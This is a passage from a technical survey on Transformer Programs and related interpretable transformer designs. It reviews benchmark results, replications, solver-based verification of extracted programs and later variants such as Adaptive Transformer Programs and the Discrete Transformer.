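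Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from the first RASP paper, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and eight for the others. Accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct. The table also shows the number of layers and heads per layer, alongside the sizes Weiss and colleagues calculated for their hand-written programs.

| Task | Accuracy | Learned: layers, heads | Hand-written: layers, heads | Lines of learned code |
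|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79% | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 713 |
| Count each token | 100% | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 160 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 3, 8 | 3, 2 | 666 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 3, 4 | 3, 1 | 733 |

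Five of the seven programs exceeded 99%. In 2023, this was good evidence that gradient descent could find working programs under such tight restrictions.

The tasks were very small, however. The sorting network had room for a start marker, an end marker and at most six numbers, each from 0 to 4. There are only 19,530 possible inputs, fewer than the 20,000 that Friedman and colleagues intended to sample for each task. The training data probably covered most of them, so a program could score well on the remaining inputs without using a method that works for lists in general.

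The learned programs are also larger than the hand-written ones, and Friedman and colleagues infer that they may work quite differently. Some of the difference comes from the search itself, which tried only networks with at least four heads per layer. In a student reproduction, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, in *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, also tried smaller networks and found one with a single layer that sorted with 100% accuracy. (They also noticed that the original paper lists one layer for the counting task, although its appendix describes a search over two or three.)

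Another reason for the extra heads is that a query value in a Transformer Program can match only one key value. The hand-written sorting program compares each token with all smaller ones, and in a Transformer Program this "less than" comparison takes several heads or additional computation in the MLPs.

Without the counting heads and numerical MLPs, accuracy fell to 83.20% for counting each token and to 55.89% for counting tokens that are equally frequent, as one would expect. But sorting reached 99.99%, and both bracket tasks stayed above 99%. The natural way to check brackets is to keep a running count of the open ones, so these programs must handle short inputs some other way.

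### Longer sequences and failures of training

Friedman and colleagues then doubled the maximum length to 16 tokens and, in the hardest setting, also doubled the vocabulary to 16. Accuracy fell for ordinary transformers, but it fell much more for Transformer Programs, and in the most difficult case the gap was over 50 percentage points. Ordinary transformers did better on every task except the two counting tasks, where the built-in counting heads probably helped Transformer Programs.

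In *Reproduction Blog*, TU Delft students Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues repeated this test on five tasks. They kept each network at the size that had worked best on short inputs, whereas the original researchers searched for a new size in each setting.

| Task | Length 8, vocabulary 8 | Length 16, vocabulary 8 | Length 16, vocabulary 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token | 99.95% | 99.92% | 99.93% |
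| Sort | 99.98% | 99.12% | 88.09% |
| List tokens by frequency | 82.07% | 74.75% | 53.76% |
| Reverse the input | 99.74% | 62.84% | 42.06% |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 64.11% | 81.74% | 71.30% |

The last task stands out because the original result for short inputs was 98.40%, compared with 64.11% in the replication. Sochirca and colleagues suspect that the original researchers used settings they did not report. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the original figure was the best of five runs and the students found this task very sensitive to randomness. More training data helped with reversal only up to a point. In the hardest setting, accuracy rose from 36% with 5,000 examples to 55% with 50,000, then fell to 51% with 100,000.

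The failure on reversal is informative because a short Transformer Program can do the task perfectly. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position. An MLP subtracts the current position from the end marker's position, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. For the input "abc", the letters are at positions 1 to 3 and the end marker is at position 4, so position 1 copies the token at position 4 − 1 = 3, which is "c".

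To find out why training missed this solution, Friedman and colleagues set parts of it by hand in a network for the hardest setting and trained the rest. They always trained the MLP's internal weights and the classifier. Each row shows the accuracy of three runs.

| What training also had to find | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| The variables that the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
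| The first head's matching table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| The variables that the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| The second head's matching table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| The variables that the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| Everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, and that attention is harder to learn than the MLP. They write that training fails if even one part of either attention layer starts out random, but their runs with a random matching table in the first head did almost as well as some of those with everything set by hand. The second head was clearly harder to learn. Its choice of variables and its matching table are each useful only if the other is right, so changing either one alone may bring no improvement for gradient descent to follow.

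One run reached only 80.8% even with every gate and table set correctly. The final program can therefore fail to work properly even when a readable solution exists and training starts very close to it.

Oosterlaar and colleagues tested a different difficulty, input length. For most tasks, they used inputs up to ten tokens longer than any in training. Accuracy on these inputs varied by task and usually improved when training covered a wider range of lengths. Only the program that counts each token was about as accurate on the longer inputs as on the training data. On reversal, the networks failed on long sequences even in the training data.

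### Finding names and classifying text

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on text written by people. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, using one dimension per word would make the matching tables enormous, so they had the network learn to represent each word with a few categorical variables. Words with the same value of a variable form a group that a reader can print and inspect.

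In one test, the network labelled the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in news sentences. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of labelled names that are right) with recall (the share of names in the text that the network finds and labels correctly).

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
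| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

The program scored higher than the standard transformer, mostly because it found more of the names. Both networks were small, with two or three layers, and started from the same existing word vectors. The comparison shows that the restrictions need not lower the score at this scale, but it didn't include a large pretrained language model.

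The extracted program explains some of the labels. One head copies part of the previous word's code. If that word belongs to a group that includes "at" and "In", the classifier raises the score for a place name, which makes sense for phrases such as "in Spain". But the group also contains "Saturday" and "match", so the rule doesn't apply only to prepositions.

On three of four text classification tasks, the standard transformer and the Transformer Program scored within about one percentage point of each other. On the fourth, sorting questions by topic, the standard transformer led by 88.6% to 85.6%. A simple classifier that ignores word order also came within about a point of the Transformer Program on the first three tasks, so they provide little evidence that a program can learn complicated reasoning about text.

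### A sorting program built from heuristics

Friedman and colleagues read the code of a smaller sorting network, with two layers and four heads per layer, to see what it had learned. The network was more than 99% accurate, and its code was about 300 lines long, not counting the classifier's weights.

A person would usually sort by comparing the numbers, as `sort_unique` does. The first head in the learned program is much cruder. At output positions 1 and 2, it checks whether the list contains a 1, and at positions 3 to 6, it checks for a 4. If the head finds the number, the classifier raises that number's score as the answer for that position.

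This guess is sensible but often wrong, since small numbers belong near the front of a sorted list and large ones near the end, but their exact positions depend on the other numbers. Sorting the list 4, 0, 1, 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 4. The head favours 1 at the first two positions and 4 at the next two, which is right at positions 2 and 4 but wrong at positions 1 and 3. Other features must outweigh it where it is wrong. The program gets the correct order by adding up many such hints, and no single line of the code does the sorting.

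The researchers also used a Python debugger to find a more elaborate two-head mechanism, which carries a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. They describe the learned programs as a mixture of fragile heuristics and sensible strategies.

Programs for other tasks contain similar shortcuts. In the task of counting how many different tokens are equally frequent, one head correctly counts how often each token occurs, but an MLP then keeps only whether that count is greater than 1. If it is, the classifier favours 1 or 2 as the final answer. This usually works for inputs of at most eight tokens, because few different tokens can occur more than once, but in a long input dozens of different tokens could.

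In the task with two types of brackets, part of the program detects an opening bracket directly followed by the wrong type of closing bracket, as in "(}". An MLP recognises the pair, and a second-layer head passes this information to later positions. This mechanism would miss "({}}", where the last bracket is wrong but no adjacent pair reveals it, so other parts of the program have to handle such cases.

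### An exact description of an unusual network

The ground truth for a Transformer Program is code derived from the network itself, whereas compiled and SIIT networks are meant to follow a program that already exists. Every head and MLP in the hard model becomes one function, and every variable in the stream becomes one variable in the code. The code and the model must therefore give the same output for every input, apart from possible rounding errors, and respond in the same way to interchange interventions. SIIT networks match their programs under these interventions only to the extent that training succeeds.

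A program can match its model exactly and still give wrong answers. The program that lists tokens by frequency gets about a quarter of its output tokens wrong, and its code describes those mistakes as precisely as the correct answers. The exact match is also guaranteed only for the hard model, not for the soft model that training optimised or for an ordinary transformer trained on the same task.

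Using the code to grade interpretability methods would take some more work. The code includes every component, even one whose output barely affects the classifier's totals, so a tester would have to decide which components belong in the correct circuit. An explanation such as "this network adds up clues about where each number usually goes" would be even harder to grade, because it isn't written explicitly in the code.

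The representations are about as unrealistic as Tracr's. Every variable lines up with the coordinate axes and keeps its own dimensions through every later layer, so an interpretability method could find it from the right coordinates. Categorical attention selects a single position. A Transformer Program also rules out superposition, since each new variable adds dimensions to the residual stream. The best sorting network has 24 heads and 12 MLPs, which bring its stream to 221 dimensions for a task that involves five different numbers.

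The algorithms are more realistic in one respect, because training selects them, but it can select only algorithms the architecture allows. The bucket sort that Weiss and colleagues found in ordinary transformers needs a count of every number in the list. A numerical head can count only one number for each query value, so counting all five numbers at every position would take about five heads. If a Transformer Program learns to sort another way, that may be because of the restrictions on its heads rather than anything about how transformers normally sort.

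### How readable the programs are

Friedman and colleagues ask whether the programs are easier to understand than ordinary networks, especially on complex tasks. They argue that readers can at least trace every piece of information through the code. A debugger can stop the program at any line and show the value of each variable, which is far easier than finding the same information in a weight matrix. For larger programs, they suggest reading the code as a collection of separate features that each make sense alone, instead of looking for one overall algorithm. They concede that the result can still be complicated and unintuitive.

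Oosterlaar and colleagues read the 300-line sorting program and found its logic hard to follow. They thought a debugger would help, but that understanding the whole program would still take a lot of effort. They also could not draw firm conclusions about the programs from their own experiments, though they acknowledge having little experience with RASP. Their difficulty with the sorting program is understandable because, although each function is simple, the answer depends on the balance of many weights that the code looks up in a table.

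In the original design, each query value can match only one key value, which keeps each line of code simple but means that some tasks need many more lines. More powerful components could shorten some programs, but they could also make them harder to read. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues let each query value match several key values, which would make "less than" easy to express. The networks performed about as well as before, but the researchers found them harder to understand. They also considered letting heads rank the possible keys by preference, as one of the RASP solutions for brackets requires. Each query value would then need an ordering of all k key values, which would make the code longer. Researchers have since tried other ways to make the components more expressive.

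## Checking whether learned Transformer Programs are correct

The code extracted from a Transformer Program describes the hard model exactly, but it can still be wrong about the task or too complicated for a person to understand. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published an audit of both problems. Some programs with perfect test scores failed on very simple inputs. They could trace individual errors through the code without working out the program's overall method.

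### Scoring complete answers

The audit covered nine tasks. Seven came from Friedman and colleagues, and the other two were versions of an addition task that Oosterlaar and colleagues introduced, in which the network adds numbers of one or two digits. In one version, a letter before each digit marks its place in the number. For each task, Lee and colleagues tried 48 configurations, combining one to four layers with 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads and 2, 4 or 8 MLPs per layer. They trained each configuration from five random seeds, for a total of 2,160 models.

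Earlier studies reported token accuracy, the share of output tokens that are correct. Lee and colleagues also calculated sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which every scored token is correct. The table shows the best model they selected for each task.

| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count each token | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the input | 99.96% | 99.79% |
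| Check brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| List tokens by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add, with place letters | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The addition program got three quarters of its tokens right but almost none of its sums, partly because the scorer also counts the filler tokens after the answer. For 12 + 34, the answer has two digits and the other three scored positions contain filler, so a program that got both digits wrong could still score 60%. The addition scores aren't directly comparable with those of Oosterlaar and colleagues, because the audit first corrected two faults in the code that generates the sums, one of which had limited the second number to a single digit.

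### Searching for inputs that fail

Perfect sequence accuracy on a test sample does not rule out failures on other inputs. To search for such failures, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool, Transformer Program Verification. It translates the hard model and the task definition into logical constraints, then passes them to Z3, a solver that determines whether any values satisfy all of them. The tool uses Z3 to search, one input length at a time, for an input on which the model's answer breaks the task's rules.

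If Z3 finds an input, the researchers run the extracted Python on it and count a failure only if the program gets it wrong. Otherwise they exclude that input and search again, up to 20 times. If Z3 proves that there is no input the program gets wrong, the program is correct at that length, provided the constraints describe the program and the task accurately. If the solver runs out of time, whether the program is correct at that length remains unknown.

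That caveat matters for the task of listing tokens by frequency. When two tokens are equally frequent, the one that appears first in the input should come first in the answer, but the constraints left out this rule. A program could therefore have passed the check and still put tied tokens in the wrong order. The solver found violations even of these weaker constraints, on inputs of just two tokens.

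For small tasks there is a simpler option, which is to run the model on every possible input. This needs no translation into constraints.

### A count without a label

In the counting task, the input has up to seven tokens from 0 to 5, and the network must output, at each position, how often the token there occurs in the input. The best program answered every test input correctly, but the solver then found that the program fails on seven copies of 4. The correct output is 7 at every position, and the program returns 6.

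The code shows why. One head correctly counts seven 4s, but the classifier can only choose from labels up to 6. The list of labels comes from the training data, which contained no example with seven equal tokens. Only six of the 279,936 possible seven-token inputs repeat a single token throughout, so a random sample of 20,000 can easily contain none.

Lee and colleagues also ran another network, with the same configuration but a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven tokens. It failed on 42 of them, including all six inputs with seven equal tokens. The other 36 failures were among the 216 inputs in which some token occurs six times. The missing label explains only the first six failures, because the label 6 was available. A test on 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from this set would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

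### Repairing the training data

To fix the counting programs, Lee and colleagues replaced about 45% of the training examples with inputs that have large counts, most of them a single token repeated across the whole input. They retrained the complete network from five seeds, and each of the five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. This is much stronger evidence than any sampled score, though it covers only inputs of up to seven tokens.

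The repaired program still reaches its answer in an odd way. Given seven copies of 4, it again counts seven, but this count raises the score for label 6 and lowers the score for label 7. Another operation adds up the counts from all seven positions to get 49, which favours label 7 enough to outweigh the first effect, and the final scores are 67.8 for label 7 and 54.4 for label 6. A reader who stopped at the line that counts the tokens would understand the count but not how the program arrives at its answer. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program needs only one head and a table that turns each count into a label.

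Sorting was harder to repair. The best sorting program had also scored 100%, but given six copies of 3, it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Five networks trained in the ordinary way failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Adding examples with large counts, at the same rate as before, fixed the inputs made of a single token repeated six times but raised the average to about 48 failures. One likely cause is that the added examples displaced others that the networks needed for training.

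After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures, one sorting network passed the exhaustive check, so it sorts every input in the set correctly. Choosing the best of 30 networks would inflate a score measured on sampled inputs, but it does not weaken an exhaustive check. The training recipe is still unreliable, because another network trained on the same mixture failed on 68 inputs.

For addition, a better balance of one-digit and two-digit numbers in the training data raised sequence accuracy from 2.73% to 58.48%, and further changes raised it to 76.30%. The new training sets were also larger, so the balance may not explain the whole improvement. The best program still answered 31 for 19 + 22, the answer you get if you forget to carry the 1.

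### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

Listing tokens by frequency remained the least accurate task after these changes. Lee and colleagues traced one error through the code. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, because 4 occurs four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The program returned 4, 4, 1.

At the second position of the answer, one head counts the 4s in the input and correctly gets four. For each possible answer, the classifier multiplies this count by a learned weight and adds the contributions of all the other variables.

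| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other variables | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer, 3, would score slightly higher than 4. The count lowers the score for 3 much more than the score for 4, so the program outputs 4 a second time. The head uses the same rule at the first two positions of the answer, and the classifier uses the same weights at every position. This count therefore changes the scores by the same amounts at both positions, even though 4 is right at the first and wrong at the second. Other variables have to favor 3 strongly enough at the second position to outweigh the count, and on this input they don't.

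Lee and colleagues then traced the same input through a program trained on more examples, many of them with ties. It returned 4, 1, 1. This time, a head correctly counted two 3s, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.129 and raised the score for 1 by 2.142. The score for 4 was only 0.005 below the winning score, so the program nearly repeated the earlier mistake.

These sums are exact, but they don't show that removing the head would correct the answer. Later operations may also read the count, and any effect they have is counted in the row for all other variables. To find out how much the answer depends on the head, one would have to change its output and rerun the rest of the program.

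The new program's reported sequence accuracy was 57.60%, compared with 16.45% before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The higher one comes from a soft model, and its test set contained more ties and no inputs with fewer than three tokens. The new network also had more training data and larger variables. In a separate comparison, requesting 50,000 ordinary examples instead of 20,000 had lowered average token accuracy from 81.78% to 69.16%.

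### From soft choices to hard ones

A soft model can be much more accurate than the program extracted from it. In one addition run, the soft model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50% after 71 passes through the training data. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted at that point answered only 14.16% of the sums correctly.

The soft model had to produce the right digits and the right filler after them, while the program only had to produce the right digits. The program's test was easier, so this slight difference in scoring can't explain the drop.

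The drop is less surprising given how soft the choices still were. The run lasted 500 passes, and if it followed the usual schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3 after 71 of them. The heads would still have been reading mixtures of variables, and the later layers would have learned to work with those mixtures. Extraction replaces each mixture with a single variable, so the later layers receive inputs they were not trained on.

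The same problem occurs in networks made of logic gates such as AND and OR, which are also trained with blended choices. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses the term discretisation gap for the change in performance when a trained soft network is converted to a hard one. It distinguishes this from the relaxation gap, the difference between the best possible soft network and the best possible hard one. It also points out that picking the most probable option for each gate may not give the best hard network, even when the conversion does not reduce performance.

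A good hard network for addition probably exists. Lee and colleagues wrote an addition program by hand that needs n + 2 layers for numbers of n digits, so it needs four for two-digit numbers, as many as the network in this run had. However, the hand-written program pads its numbers to a fixed width and may need larger lookup tables, so it doesn't prove that this network could have learned to add perfectly.

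Waiting until the choices have become hard avoids the sudden drop at extraction, but accuracy can still decline as they harden. The same addition run ended at 56.12%, about 34 percentage points below its soft peak. On the task of counting equally frequent tokens, Lee and colleagues trained five seeds on improved data, and all five soft models exceeded 99.89% at some point. Their final sequence accuracies were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%. The average is about 80%, but reporting only the best seed, as is common in this field, would give 100%.

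*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a possible remedy from logic gate networks. At each training step, the network computes its output with hard choices, and only the gradients come from the soft ones. This kept the discretisation gap consistently small. Making the choices in Transformer Programs hard from the start of training might help too, although it could make good combinations of variables more difficult to find. The other changes to training that Lee and colleagues tried, including some from a later design called Adaptive Transformer Programs, brought no consistent improvement.

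### How far a solver can check

The solver became too slow as inputs got longer. For the best program that counts equally frequent tokens, Z3 took about 100 minutes to rule out errors on inputs of length seven (a start marker and six tokens). At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. The program's training data also included inputs one token longer, which this check did not cover.

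Running every input is feasible only for very small tasks. With two types of brackets and 15 brackets per input, there are more than a billion possibilities. A solver can still be useful, because a single failure is enough to show that a program is wrong. In one confirmed failure on this task, the program marked a sequence as invalid and then, one bracket later, as valid so far, although no later bracket can make an invalid sequence valid. For a deeper network on the same task, the solver reached its time limit.

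Checks that cover every input length are possible for some simpler programs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, built a verifier for C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting. It translates programs into a language that existing tools can check quickly. These tools can prove, for example, that two programs accept the same inputs at any length. No method can settle every such question, but generating and checking a program took at most 300 seconds in total for each of their test problems. The programs come from people or from a search based on examples. Because none were extracted from a trained network, a proof about a program applies to a network only if someone also shows that the network matches the program.

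Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that a circuit with three connections in a network about the size of GPT-2 small chooses the right closing quotation mark on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. To make the proof manageable, Somani removed the network's normalisation layers and replaced an attention head in the circuit with a short program, so the proof applies to the altered network. In an earlier search that replaced no heads, Somani found a circuit for choosing a closing bracket that was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The errors in the audit's counting program also appeared only when it was tested on other inputs.

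### Reading the ranking programs

The two programs for listing tokens by frequency have 2,145 and 2,022 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights. Each has 96 learned components, with 16 heads and 8 MLPs in each of its four layers. Lee and colleagues used traces to single out one head in each program and explain one position of the answer to one input. Lookup tables combine the counts with other values, and different inputs can take different branches, so the same head may matter for different reasons at other positions or on other inputs. Lee and colleagues say they explained particular errors but did not recover either program's full ranking algorithm.

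The ranking errors also show a weakness in Friedman and colleagues' advice to read large programs feature by feature. The head that counts 4s is very clear, and its count is correct. The mistake is in how the classifier combines that count with dozens of other variables, so a reader who examines the features one at a time won't find it.

Some of the difficulty comes from the design of Transformer Programs. To break a tie, a program has to determine which of two tokens came first, but its heads can't directly compare positions. In their hand-written ranking program, Lee and colleagues got around this with a lookup table that contains the answer for every combination of counts and first positions. The table grows roughly as Nⱽ, where N is the length of the input and V is the number of different tokens. For inputs of length eight with six different tokens, it has about 262,000 entries, so it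 is not much shorter than a list of the answers to all 335,922 possible inputs. A more compact solution may exist.

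## Later designs for transformers trained to be readable

Some errors in Transformer Programs arise because each component can do so little, and others appear when training replaces soft choices with hard ones. Later researchers changed the constraints in different ways. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) kept the named variables but gave the attention heads more freedom. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made every variable an ordinary number, so that formulas could describe what the network does with it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights at zero, then looked for small circuits inside them rather than trying to extract programs.

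| Design | What it constrains | What it has done | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Transformer Program | Variables keep separate dimensions, and heads combine matching tables with scores | Short algorithmic tasks, labelling names, classifying text | Python code, meant to match the network |
| Discrete Transformer | Every variable is one number, heads copy and small MLPs calculate | Arithmetic, logic and simple physics on short sequences | Formulas fitted to the network's behaviour |
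| Weight-sparse transformer | The number of nonzero weights | Predicting Python code | A circuit for one narrow task at a time |

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

The original Transformer Programs learn their discrete choices with Gumbel-Softmax, which always gives every option some weight. Lai-Dang and colleagues thought that this often led to poor programs, so they gradually replace it with a variant of sparsemax. Sparsemax finds the weights closest to the options' scores that are non-negative and add up to 1, and it can give an option a weight of exactly zero. Suppose two options have scores of 1.0 and 0.4 after adding noise. At a temperature of 3, softmax gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and sparsemax gives 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, softmax gives 0.77 and 0.23, but sparsemax has already settled on 1 and 0. The network uses a blend of the two:

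weights = (1 − α) × softmax weights + α × sparsemax weights, where α = (τ₁ − τ)/(τ₁ − τ₂)

As the temperature τ falls from τ₁ to τ₂, α rises from 0 to 1. The paper's appendix wrongly reverses these values, setting α to 1 above τ₁ and to 0 below τ₂. Anyone who followed the appendix would use sparsemax before the transition and softmax after it.

Another change is uncertainty-aware attention. Each categorical head now computes two attention patterns, one from the usual matching table and one from continuous scores for every pair of positions. A gate g between 0 and 1 then combines them:

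attention = g × table pattern + (1 − g) × score pattern

A small neural network computes g from the distance between the table pattern and a reference pattern. The distance is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns. A large distance counts as uncertainty and is supposed to shift attention towards the scores. The reference starts evenly spread over all positions and gradually approaches a one-position version of the table pattern. By the end of training, only about 0.3% of the even spread remains, so a table that selects one position almost coincides with its reference. The gate should then receive nearly the same input every time, indicating little uncertainty.

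This gate makes it less clear that the code matches the network. In the original design, each head becomes one Python function that behaves identically. Lai-Dang and colleagues write that extraction works essentially as before, but they do not explain how the gate appears in the code, and their printed matching functions include neither the scores nor the gate. If g ended at 0.9, a tenth of the attention would still come from the scores, and code that used only the table could give a different answer from the network.

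The last change affects counting. An original counting head sums a variable that is always 1 over the matching positions. The adaptive version first adds to each 1 a number that depends on the position, partly learned and partly taken from fixed sine waves. If position 1 added 0.1, position 2 added 0.2 and so on, matches at positions 1 and 3 would give 2.4, and matches at positions 2 and 4 would give 2.6. The original head would return 2 for both. The extra information could help a program that lists tokens by frequency break ties. However, a head that counts over eight positions can now produce up to 256 different totals instead of nine, so any lookup table that uses them may become much longer.

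### Gains that depend on the baseline

Lai-Dang and colleagues compared their design with the 2023 original on eight small tasks. They counted active rules and operations as lines, so their line counts are not comparable with those Friedman and colleagues reported.

| Task | Original: accuracy, lines | Adaptive: accuracy, lines |
|---|---|---|
| Find the number that followed a letter | 100%, 107 | 100%, 101 |
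| Reverse the input | 99.74%, 859 | 99.99%, 779 |
| Count each token | 99.94%, 199 | 99.95%, 189 |
| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 66.78%, 586 | 91.81%, 513 |
| Sort | 99.98%, 945 | 99.86%, 895 |
| List tokens by frequency | 76.44%, 1,334 | 80.80%, 894 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.69%, 1,297 | 99.93%, 1,086 |
| Check brackets, two types | 97.98%, 1,316 | 98.14%, 1,065 |

The gain of 25 percentage points on equally frequent tokens was measured against an unusually weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40% with the original design by keeping the best of five runs, which is better than the adaptive result. When Lee and colleagues trained the original design on this task from five random seeds, the share of completely correct answers ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%. A difference between seeds could therefore account for the whole gain.

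The programs got shorter on every task. The reduction was largest for text classification, where the program that identifies the type of a question shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. But shorter code can be just as hard to understand. In the adaptive program for equally frequent tokens, one head matches positions 0, 3 and 4 with position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 with position 6. This takes fewer lines than the corresponding head in the original program, but a reader can't tell why those positions belong together.

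Lai-Dang and colleagues tested each change separately on the task of listing tokens by frequency. Removing uncertainty-aware attention from the full design lowered accuracy from 80.80% to 75.01%, and removing either of the other two changes lowered it by two to three points. Adding only the smoother transition to the original design lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61%, and adding only position-aware counting made almost no difference, so any benefit seems to depend on combining the changes.

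In their October 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues tried the combination on the same task and got much worse results. Five networks of the original design had an average token accuracy of 81.78%, and five with the adaptive changes averaged 64.98%. The best adaptive network reached 68.91%, below the 80.90% of the worst original network.

The auditors wrote their own implementation, made all the changes at once and also altered how the network represents its inputs, so the trial does not show which change made the results worse or whether the published method would have failed too. It does show that the gains are hard to reproduce from the description. The networks of the original design also started from a higher level than in the 2025 comparison, which left less room for improvement.

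### A network that calculates with single numbers

Zhang and colleagues adopted the smoother transition for their own design, the Discrete Transformer, and used it successfully on many small tasks. Their residual stream is a list of numbers at each position, one per variable. Components learn which variables to read, and each appends its result to the list as a new variable. As in the original Transformer Programs, this rules out superposition, but a variable can now have any value, including a fraction.

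An attention head works as a pointer. It selects one variable as the query and one as the key, turns each number into a vector to compare them flexibly, and adds a learned bonus for each distance between positions. As the temperature falls, the head settles on a single position and copies a number from there unchanged. Small MLPs do all the nonlinear arithmetic, each reading two numbers and producing one. The final answer is a weighted sum of the variables.

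After training, Zhang and colleagues describe the two kinds of component separately. They run each attention head on validation data and test two hypotheses about it:

- It always looks back by the same number of positions.
- It picks the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.

The researchers accept a hypothesis if it holds often enough. The heads that fit neither hypothesis were irrelevant, because later components did not use their outputs or the outputs were negligible. But a new task can require a new hypothesis. For a task that involves looking up a value by its key, they had to add one about matching keys.

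For each small MLP, the researchers record many inputs and outputs and give them to PySR, a symbolic regression program. PySR evolves a population of formulas, favouring those that are accurate and short. The researchers then start from the final weighted sum, drop variables with very small weights, and substitute the description of each remaining component until only the input is left.

### Recovering the parity of two bits

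One of the tasks is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Call the current bit x and the previous bit p. In the trained network, two heads both learned to look back by one position, so both copy p. PySR described the MLP that uses these values as

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

The final output was −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.10p + 0.07p, where the last two terms come from the two identical heads. With these rounded coefficients, the recovered program gives:

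| p | x | v | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.474 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.633 | −0.014 | 0 |

Multiplying out the brackets gives roughly −2.00xp + 0.99x + 0.99p + 0.01. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to x + p − 2xp, an exact formula for parity that is much easier to read than a Transformer Program.

However, the formula is not a direct translation of the MLP's weights. If the MLP uses ReLUs, as the paper suggests, its output consists of flat pieces, while the product xp is curved, so the two can agree on all four pairs of bits and disagree almost everywhere else. This is harmless here because the inputs are always bits, but it matters when a variable can take many values. A Transformer Program would have listed the four cases in a lookup table, which is less elegant than the formula but equivalent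 to what its MLP does.

### The task suite and the failures

The suite contains 29 tasks, mostly taken from a benchmark for MIPS, an earlier method from Michaud and colleagues (2024). MIPS extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store a summary of the tokens so far in a hidden state. MIPS converts that state into whole numbers and then searches for formulas. Zhang and colleagues left out benchmark tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators cannot express, so the comparison covers problems that suit their method.

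Programs from the Discrete Transformer perfectly solved 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and MIPS had solved 21. Both fell short on `div_3`, `magnetic` and `balanced_parenthesis`, where the Discrete Transformer scored 67%, 2% and 98%. On `bit_addition`, it scored 99% and MIPS scored 100%. The Discrete Transformer's advantage was on the other five tasks, such as following a damped oscillation, which involve fractions that MIPS cannot handle. Its typical error on these was below 0.01.

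The researchers' setup also made some tasks easier. Where an answer depends on the whole history, the network can read earlier answers as well as the input. For `spring`, it learned the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where y is the answer and x the input. When the researchers hid the last two answers, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. The rules are equivalent, since replacing yₜ₋₁ in the first with yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃ + xₜ₋₁ gives the second. Similarly, a network normally used an MLP to find the larger of two numbers, but learned to use attention when it had no MLPs. The recovered algorithm therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn.

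Each head copies from one position and each MLP normally combines two numbers, so combining information from many positions can take many layers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some computations may need more layers as the input grows. Their benchmark networks had only one or two layers, and the sequences had ten elements. Training can also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. A two-layer network with two-input MLPs failed to learn the parity of three bits, although it could have combined two bits in the first layer and added the third in the second. The network did learn it when the MLPs could take three inputs.

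### Fitted formulas and translated code

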